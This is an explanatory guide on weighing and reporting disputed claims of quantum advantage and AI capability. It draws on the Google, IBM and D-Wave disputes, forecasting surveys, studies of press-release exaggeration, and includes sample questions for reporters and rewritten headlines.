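Google's announcement was defensible as a claim about the methods Google knew in October 2019, but it overstated the time classical computers need by a factor of more than a billion.

### Quantum Echoes and one failed method

Google's 2025 Quantum Echoes result has held up better so far. The company's Willow chip runs a random circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures another qubit. Without the disturbance, the two runs would cancel and the result would be exactly 1. The actual value shows how the disturbance spread. It is a single number, so another quantum computer could check it, which is not true of Sycamore's random strings.

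The claim concerns a harder version, on 65 qubits, in which the chip runs the sequence twice. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 13,000 times as long as the chip to reach similar accuracy. One classical method reproduced the easier version on up to 40 qubits, and Google expects that method to handle 95 qubits with substantial computing power.

Google had not tested belief propagation, the tensor-network shortcut used to overturn IBM's 2023 claim and much of D-Wave's. Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*. With moderate computing power, the method failed on two of the experiment's 23-qubit circuits. When the team replaced the circuits' strongly entangling operations with weakly entangling ones, the same program gave accurate answers with little computation on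 up to 28 qubits. This control shows that the program worked and that the entanglement caused the failure.

The paper should still change a forecaster's estimate only a little. Suppose the claim has a 50% chance of being true and, if it is false, there is a 20% chance that belief propagation is the classical method that can match the chip. Ruling out belief propagation then raises the claim's probability to 56%. But Bermejo and colleagues expected the method to fail before they began, so 5% may be a fairer figure than 20%, which would raise the probability only to 51%. They also work at Google, and the evidence would be stronger if people who wanted the method to succeed had tried it and failed.

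### Track records

The starting figure should reflect how earlier claims of the same kind turned out. For annealers, that depends on which version of the claim one counts:

| Claim | Against the rivals in the paper | Against every classical method |
|---|---|---|
| 2013: 3,600 times faster than CPLEX | holds | false by June 2013 |
| 2015: 10⁸ times faster than simulated annealing | holds | false, as Google's paper conceded |
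| 2017: up to 2,600 times faster than competing software | holds | false within seven weeks |
| 2024: better scaling than PT-ICM on approximate answers | holds | false by 2025 |
| 2025: magnet simulations beyond classical reach | holds for matrix product states | false for some cases, open for others |

With so few cases, the success rates of 100% in the middle column and 0% in the last are of little use to a forecaster. Even if 53% of claims like those in the last column were true in the long run, four in a row would fail about 5% of the time. A standard correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Applied to the four settled cases in the last column, it gives a success rate of one in six, or 17%, close to the 20% at the start of this section. The cases are not independent, since all five concern D-Wave's hardware, and they were included because people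 disputed them.

A wider sample has the same problem. LaRose lists eleven claims of quantum advantage up to 2024 and classes two as refuted, four as weakly refuted, two as challenged and three as unrefuted. But all four weak refutations come from one classical algorithm, and two of the three unrefuted claims come from one Google paper. The third is D-Wave's magnet simulation, which LaRose classified before it was challenged in 2025. One of the refuted claims was IBM's, which Kshetrimayum and colleagues describe as "short-lived". A classical program reproduced IBM's shallower circuits on a laptop in under ten seconds, but on the deepest circuits the classical methods still disagreed with one another over part of the range.

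A maker's poor record should lower the starting probability, but never to zero, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. In 2017 a reader asked Aaronson why D-Wave's claims deserved any consideration. He replied that physicists he trusted found the machine scientifically interesting, and that most people would not accept past failures as a reason to ignore a new claim.

### "Did this model do it?" and "When will any model do it?"

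A quantum speedup is relative to the best classical programs. Sycamore lost its lead in 2024 because those programs had improved, although its own performance had not changed. An AI model's score is usually absolute. If a model really solved 25% of a fixed set of problems, rivals' later results don't change that, and if it didn't, a later model may soon do so. The probability that a quantum speedup still stands therefore tends to fall as rivals improve classical programs, whereas the probability that some AI model has reached a given level can only rise.

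AI claims therefore need two forecasts, one of whether the model performs as claimed and one of whether any model will reach that level by a given date. Suppose there is a 36% chance that a new model performs as its developer says and, if it doesn't, a 70% chance that some model will within a year. The chance that the level is reached by then is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.7, or 81%, even though the developer's claim is probably false.

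OpenAI, for example, reported that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Outsiders never reproduced that result, but by the end of 2025 the best score on the benchmark was 40.7%.

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu, at three to one, that by 2030 no AI would autonomously write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. Litt stood to lose $750 or win $250, so the bet was a good one only if the chance of an AI doing this was below 25%. Litt conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced new results by its Astra model. No AI had written such a paper yet, but Litt expected one very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, an interview from that month, Litt says that claims about AI were "dramatically overhyped at the time" of the bet and that many have since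 come true. Litt had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, an assumption that turned out to be false.

The contrast between the two fields has exceptions. Quantum hardware improves too, and at the end of 2024 LaRose still listed Google's larger experiments of 2023, on 67 and 70 qubits, as unrefuted. Some AI claims are relative to human performance. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models were "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the models have kept improving. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' work, but a comparison with a two-year-old human baseline should state the baseline's date.

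### Too sceptical and too credulous

Forecasters have made both kinds of mistake about AI, sometimes in the same survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, who made predictions for the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
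| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Many of those who guessed too low on Cybench had overestimated how much developers would withhold high hacking scores.

The survey also shows how people changed their forecasts after a doubtful announcement, because OpenAI previewed o3 partway through it. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low before the preview and about 10% too high afterwards. Epoch AI calls this a slight overreaction, and one of its writers had expected a score above 50%. The later forecasts were still closer to the truth, even though outsiders never reproduced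 the score that prompted them, so an announcement that is weak evidence about one model can still be good evidence about where the field is going.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it. That suggests overconfidence, but one surprising year for sales could have caused it, because all 111 ranges were for the same outcome.

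The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred on several measures. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compares its forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 with the actual 74.5%, and estimates that overall progress on its measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. However, its forecast of OpenAI's revenue was slightly too low.

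The worst errors in forecasting AI's progress in mathematics came from scepticism. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports that individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend across the tournament's settled questions. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal.

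The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a survey published in November 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 6% a year. Within twelve months, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. Events with a 6% chance do sometimes happen, so this miss alone would prove little, but together with the Olympiad result it suggests that experts systematically underestimated how fast AI would progress.

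On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis moved from the 2040s in July to around 2035 just before the announcement. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that many users rarely revise their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still much later than 2026. OpenAI's October release had given some warning, because it included a partial result towards the hypothesis. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that when someone at a dinner on 19 November asked whether an AI proof was still several years away, he answered that one could no longer be sure of such things, because AI had already proved part of it.

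Updating the probability was easy once the proof was out and independent checks had confirmed it. On 22 November, Häggström (2026) answered the title question of *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* with "Probably", which was, if anything, a little cautious.

Some traders then went too far the other way. P versus NP, another of the seven problems, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Within about a week, a market's price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. That rise would be justified only if the Riemann proof were at least 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is resolved before 2028 as in one where it isn't. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction but thought 5% had been too low.

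### Writing a question that can be settled

A forecast can count toward a track record only if people can later agree on whether it came true. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer in a copy from June 2026 was December 2035. The Riemann proof does not clearly meet either condition, since Alpöge guided the work and released it as computer code. A forecaster could therefore have been badly wrong about AI and still do well on this question. The experts' survey set a much easier condition, which Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives as "solve or substantially assist in solving".

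Two prediction markets on the same subject show good and bad drafting. *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* by June 2025 required at least two reputable papers and an AI credited as the primary solver. It allowed human direction and postponed the decision if experts disagreed. Its main gap was that it set no limit on the postponement. *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* had a title that ended in 2028 but a closing date at the end of 2027. A user also had to ask how much human help would count, so the market's price of 24% could mean several different things.

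Even a careful survey can have trouble settling its questions. OpenAI dropped "persuasion" from its list of risks in April 2025, so Epoch AI could not settle a question about it. The starting score for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's test and the final one from Epoch AI's, which often gives lower results. After Epoch AI published its review, the best OSWorld score changed from 66.3% to 72.6%, which would have reversed the outcome of a bet on whether a model would pass 70%.

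Settling six points in advance prevents most of these disputes. Here they are for an AI question and a quantum one, with illustrative thresholds:

| | AI question | Quantum question |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A model solves at least 10 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős | A classical program matches the annealer's error on 54-qubit cubic lattices with ±1 couplings and 20 ns anneals |
| Named source | Epoch AI's own test | A paper with public code, scored against D-Wave's published 2025 data |
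| Version | Any model on sale to the public on the day of the test | The processor in the 2025 *Science* paper, not a newer one |
| Budget | One attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours for each | At most 1,000 graphics-processor hours per lattice |
| Deadline | Results published by 31 December 2027 | Paper posted by 31 December 2027 |
| Later corrections | The figure that stands on 31 March 2028 is final | The same |

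The rule on which model versions count determines whether an AI forecast is about when a capability level will be reached or whether one announcement was true. If "any model on sale" counts, the forecast is about when. A question about one announcement has to name the exact model and release date, and should become void if the developer withdraws the model before anyone can test it.

Each question also needs a rule for the awkward case most likely to arise. By the end of October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, and a model with web access could look up those solutions. The AI question should therefore count only problems with no published solution on the day of the test.

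## Reporting a disputed claim

Tindall and colleagues at the Flatiron Institute challenged D-Wave's 2025 magnet simulations in a paper that gave timings for one server processor and one graphics card. In March 2025, Science News' *A quantum computing milestone is immediately challenged by a supercomputer* had credited the same project to a supercomputer. In May 2026 the Simons Foundation, which funds the institute, announced that the team was "even able to use a personal laptop to solve the problem". Further down, its press release reports, more modestly, that Tindall did many of the initial calculations on a laptop. By July the laptop was in a TechNews headline, *破解「量子專屬」神話，科學家僅用普通筆電成功挑戰高難度量子運算* (2026), which credits scientists with taking on a hard quantum computation using "only an ordinary laptop".

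### Coverage of D-Wave in 2013 and 2015

Two studies of D-Wave's machines appeared in spring 2013. One, from the University of Southern California (USC), found evidence of quantum annealing but no speed advantage over simulated annealing. The other, by McGeoch and Wang, reported a 3,600-fold speed advantage over CPLEX. Aaronson complained that journalists preferred the second study, perhaps because they did not want to hear that the first had found no speed advantage. D-Wave's founder, Geordie Rose, claimed that the machine was "better at something than any other option available", and Aaronson found the press repeating this uncritically.

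He compared the episode to a biotech startup that claims its gene therapy beats the best drugs, based on one trial against the wrong drugs. The right drugs beat the therapy in a second trial, but hardly any newspaper mentions it. A reporter who read only McGeoch and Wang's paper could have got every number right and still misled readers, because the contrary evidence was in the USC paper.

In 2015 Google's team wrote in its paper that its 100-million-fold lead over simulated annealing was not a quantum speedup. The popular version, as Aaronson summarised it, was that D-Wave had beaten standard chips by that factor and settled whether its machine was truly quantum. Steve Jurvetson, who had invested in D-Wave, celebrated in the comments on Aaronson's blog by quoting Karl Popper on falsification. Aaronson wrote that the paper explained its caveats "as clearly as one could ask", so he had little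 to add to it. Reading the paper would have prevented this mistake, but preventing the 2013 one required a call to someone who knew the other study.

### How exaggeration gets into the news

Psychologists have measured how research claims become exaggerated in press releases and news, though in health research rather than computing. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 British universities issued in 2011, the papers they were based on, and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. They found that 40% of the releases contained exaggerated advice to readers, 33% presented a correlation as a cause, and 36% overstated what research on animals or cells meant for people.

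In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of news stories that exaggerated when the release had exaggerated and when it had not.

| Type of exaggeration | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release did not | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release did not |
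|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The result for advice did not hold up. Bratton and colleagues suspect this is because their definition of exaggerated advice also counts sensible additions, such as a reminder not to eat too much chocolate. The other two results barely changed. In 2011, 81% of news stories made an exaggerated causal claim after an exaggerated release, compared with 18% after a release that did not exaggerate. The odds were 20 times higher, but a reporter should not write "20 times as likely", because 81% is only 4.5 times 18%.

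These studies cannot show that the releases caused the exaggeration, since a scientist might oversell the work to both the press office and the reporter. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomised trial with nine press offices and 312 releases. They suggested edits to each release, which the press offices could refuse, and chosen at random from four options: a headline and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, both of these, or only a harmless synonym swap.

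Among the 2,257 news items that followed, 56% of headlines matched the evidence when the researchers had suggested better wording, compared with 52% when they had not. The effect on main claims was too small to distinguish from chance. The trial was a weak test because many of the releases the researchers left alone were already careful, and press offices rejected many suggestions. When the researchers sorted releases by their final wording, the gap in headlines was much wider, 60% to 32%, but that comparison was not randomized.

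Careful wording did not reduce news coverage in the trial, where 55% of releases made the news with or without the suggestions. Neither British observational study found that exaggeration significantly increased coverage. But a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so press officers may have some reason to fear that caution will reduce it.

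### "Overturns" and "stands"

The Simons Foundation issued its release on 21 May 2026, and D-Wave answered five days later. Here are the main statements in each, checked against the scientific papers.

| Statement | Do the papers support it? |
|---|---|
| **Simons Foundation:** the work "overturns" a claim of quantum supremacy | Goes further. The team simulated three of the four main lattice types, and only with fine couplings. |
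| Classical computers can tackle "a class of problems" once claimed for quantum computers | Yes, most clearly for cylinders and diamond lattices. |
| The problem involves hundreds of qubits in "square, cubic or diamond lattices" | Partly. D-Wave also used bicliques, and the classical runs on cubic lattices stopped at 54 qubits. |
| D-Wave's team had called its feat impossible for classical computers | Partly. The 2024 preprint concludes that "no known approach" could match the annealer in reasonable time, but its abstract ends with a flat "cannot". |
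| **D-Wave:** its supremacy result "stands" | Goes further. Classical methods had matched part of it. |
| The Flatiron work does not reproduce "the full scope" of the experiment | Yes. |
| It omits the largest lattices | Partly. This is true of cubic lattices and bicliques. The largest cylinder equalled D-Wave's, and diamond runs reached 900 qubits, though with only internal checks on accuracy. |
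| Matrix product states would need nearly a million years | Yes, as an estimate for that one method. |
| D-Wave's analysis "showed" that the Flatiron method is ineffective on bicliques | Goes further. Nocera and colleagues gave a reason to expect this but reported no test of it. |
| The hard cases are "beyond the reach of current classical methods" | Goes further. The analysis tested one classical method. |

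Both headlines overstate the result, in opposite directions, though more accurate sentences appear lower down. The best short description came from D-Wave's side a year earlier, when King and colleagues wrote in their *Comment on* the Flatiron paper that the classical advances "narrow" the claim, a word neither release uses. Neither headline meets the standard that D-Wave's chief executive, Alan Baratz, called for at the end of his company's release: "We should all hold ourselves to a higher standard when communicating scientific results."

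### From 567 qubits to 5,000

The trade publication Quantum Computing Report followed D-Wave's release closely but added that the 2025 experiment had used "over 5,000 qubits" on an Advantage2 processor. King and colleagues wrote in their comment that their largest original simulation used 567 qubits, and their later extension reached only 3,367.

The 5,000-qubit figure does not appear in D-Wave's release. One likely source is the introduction to the preprint by King and colleagues, which cites an earlier D-Wave study on more than 5,000 qubits. Another is the older Advantage system, which launched with more than 5,000 (D-Wave, 2020). The Advantage2 has never had that many. D-Wave's data sheets (2024, 2025) list more than 1,200 qubits for the prototype and more than 4,400 for the finished product. A reporter could have caught the error in a few minutes by looking up the chip's qubit count.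 Reporters should also ask how many qubits the experiment used, since that is usually fewer than the chip has.

The same trade story used stronger language than D-Wave had. Nocera and colleagues had called loop corrections "ineffective" on bicliques because these lattices contain too many loops. D-Wave wrote that the paper "showed" this, and according to the trade story, the corrections proved "mathematically ineffective".

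### Interests on every side

D-Wave's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, so the company benefits if readers believe its result stands. Its release includes the ticker symbol and a legal notice that investors should not rely unduly on its forward-looking statements.

D-Wave's challengers also had something to gain. The Simons Foundation used its release to promote ITensor, the Flatiron Institute's software library. Tindall and colleagues declared no competing interests, and nothing suggests they had money at stake, but winning a public contest helps a method's reputation. One of them, Miles Stoudenmire, explained why they picked D-Wave's problem: "Why not pick this one that has a big claim attached to it?"

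A maker's customers and rivals can even help fund the same paper. Lockheed Martin bought a D-Wave One and installed it at USC in 2011, according to *How to test the "quantumness" of a quantum computer?* (2014). *Reexamining classical and quantum models for the D-Wave One processor* lists Lockheed in its acknowledgements among the funders of two of its authors, Tameem Albash and Daniel Lidar. Microsoft Research, whose parent company has its own quantum computing programme, helped fund the other two. By then Lidar had already co-written the 2014 study that found no speedup on the USC machine, a result that a customer is unlikely to have wanted.

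People with an interest in a claim can choose a flattering test, hold back bad results or describe a modest result as a triumph, but their interest does not make their measurements wrong. Sanjeeb Dash, whose rerun of CPLEX undid the 3,600-fold figure, worked for IBM, but his argument depended on timings that others could repeat. A reporter who dismissed everyone with an interest would have almost nobody left to quote on D-Wave, and would still not know who was right. A claim needs more checking the more it depends on someone's word. Claims about a published program depend on it very little, but claims about an AI model that only its developer can run depend on it almost entirely.

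A report should still tell readers about a quoted expert's ties to the maker. Science News did this well in 2025, when it quoted Lidar's praise for D-Wave's simulations and explained that he had taken part in neither study but works with a D-Wave device.

### Before publication

These questions go to the vendor and its press office:

1. Which sentence in the paper supports your headline?
2. Which numbers did you measure, and which did you estimate? For an estimate, what method and what hardware did you assume?
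3. What did the system compete against, and who set up the rival?
4. Can a customer use the version you tested, with the same settings and budget?
5. Who else has published on this question in the past year, and did anyone get a different answer?
6. What result would make you withdraw the claim?

The sixth question should also go to the critics. Someone who can't name such a result is not describing a testable disagreement.

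The reporter then needs to call at least three people. The first is an author of the paper. The second is a specialist in the rival method, who has a reason to look for weaknesses. For a quantum claim, that is someone who writes classical simulation code, and for an AI benchmark, it is the benchmark's owner or someone who has tested the released model. The third is an expert who has published on neither side. Affiliation alone is a poor guide to which side someone is on. In the 2025 dispute, Anders Sandvik of Boston University co-authored D-Wave's paper, while Dries Sels, from the same physics department, worked on the Flatiron paper. It helps to send each person the exact sentence that will appear in print, because people who disagree about a headline can often agree on specific wording.

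"Experts are divided" tells readers almost nothing. The wording should show what kind of evidence exists and where it stops:

| Evidence | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Only the vendor has run the test | "The company reports a score of 80%. No outside group has repeated the test." |
| The classical time is an estimate | "The researchers estimate that one classical method would take 110 years." |
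| A rival has matched part of the result | "A classical program matched the machine on small diamond lattices. Nobody has matched it on the largest cubic ones." |
| Experts disagree | "Both groups accept the small-scale results. They disagree about whether the method works on larger problems." |

A story about a disputed claim also needs dates for follow-up checks. Researchers in classical computing answered D-Wave's 2017 claim in just over six weeks, but took two years to seriously weaken Google's 2019 claim. LaRose describes a classical simulation of IBM's 2023 experiment that was posted that September and ran in two seconds on a laptop. Checking after two months, one year and two years would have caught all three responses. A new version of the paper, a direct reply from a rival group or a change to the product is also a reason to check again.

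If a story was wrong when it appeared, it needs a correction. If it was right but is now out of date because of new work, a dated note at the top is fairer than a correction. Science News wrote in 2025 that the quantum computer "indisputably excelled" on bicliques, and that whether a classical computer could simulate them was an open question. That passage now needs a dated note because of the classical results of 2026.

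### Two headlines from 2026

Some headlines already attribute or qualify the claims they report. *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026) attributes the claim to IBM's scientists. Hernández included a useful "(yet)" in "No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks", but the finding covers only some Ising spin glasses.

The quantum headline to rewrite comes from Starr (2026), in *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer*. The full headline puts the supercomputer's time at a century. The word "could" is a fair hedge, and the story itself is careful, but the headline leaves out the task and the classical method. IBM's Nighthawk r2 chip ran random circuits on 61 of its 120 qubits and produced a million samples. The researchers estimated that one method, tensor-network contraction, would need 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations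 to do the same, or about 110 years on the supercomputer Frontier. That assumes Frontier sustains roughly a third of 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the full 10¹⁸, the time would be 38 years. The first author works at BlueQubit, a quantum software company, and the paper is a preprint. A better headline would be:

> IBM chip samples random 61-qubit circuits in 19 seconds; team estimates 110 years for one classical method on Frontier

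The AI headline comes from Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. It is accurate, but a reader could easily think that AI had settled whether quantum computers are faster. The proof concerns the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which is about how often a computer has to read its input. For yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer reads than a classical one. A startup, Physical Superintelligence, found the proof with a research system running an Anthropic model that the public cannot use. A better headline would be:

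> Startup's AI proves quantum computers can't use exponentially fewer input reads than classical ones on most random inputs

The subheading can add that the theorem covers yes-or-no questions, that it concerns the number of reads, not running time, and that the proof checker Lean has verified the proof.
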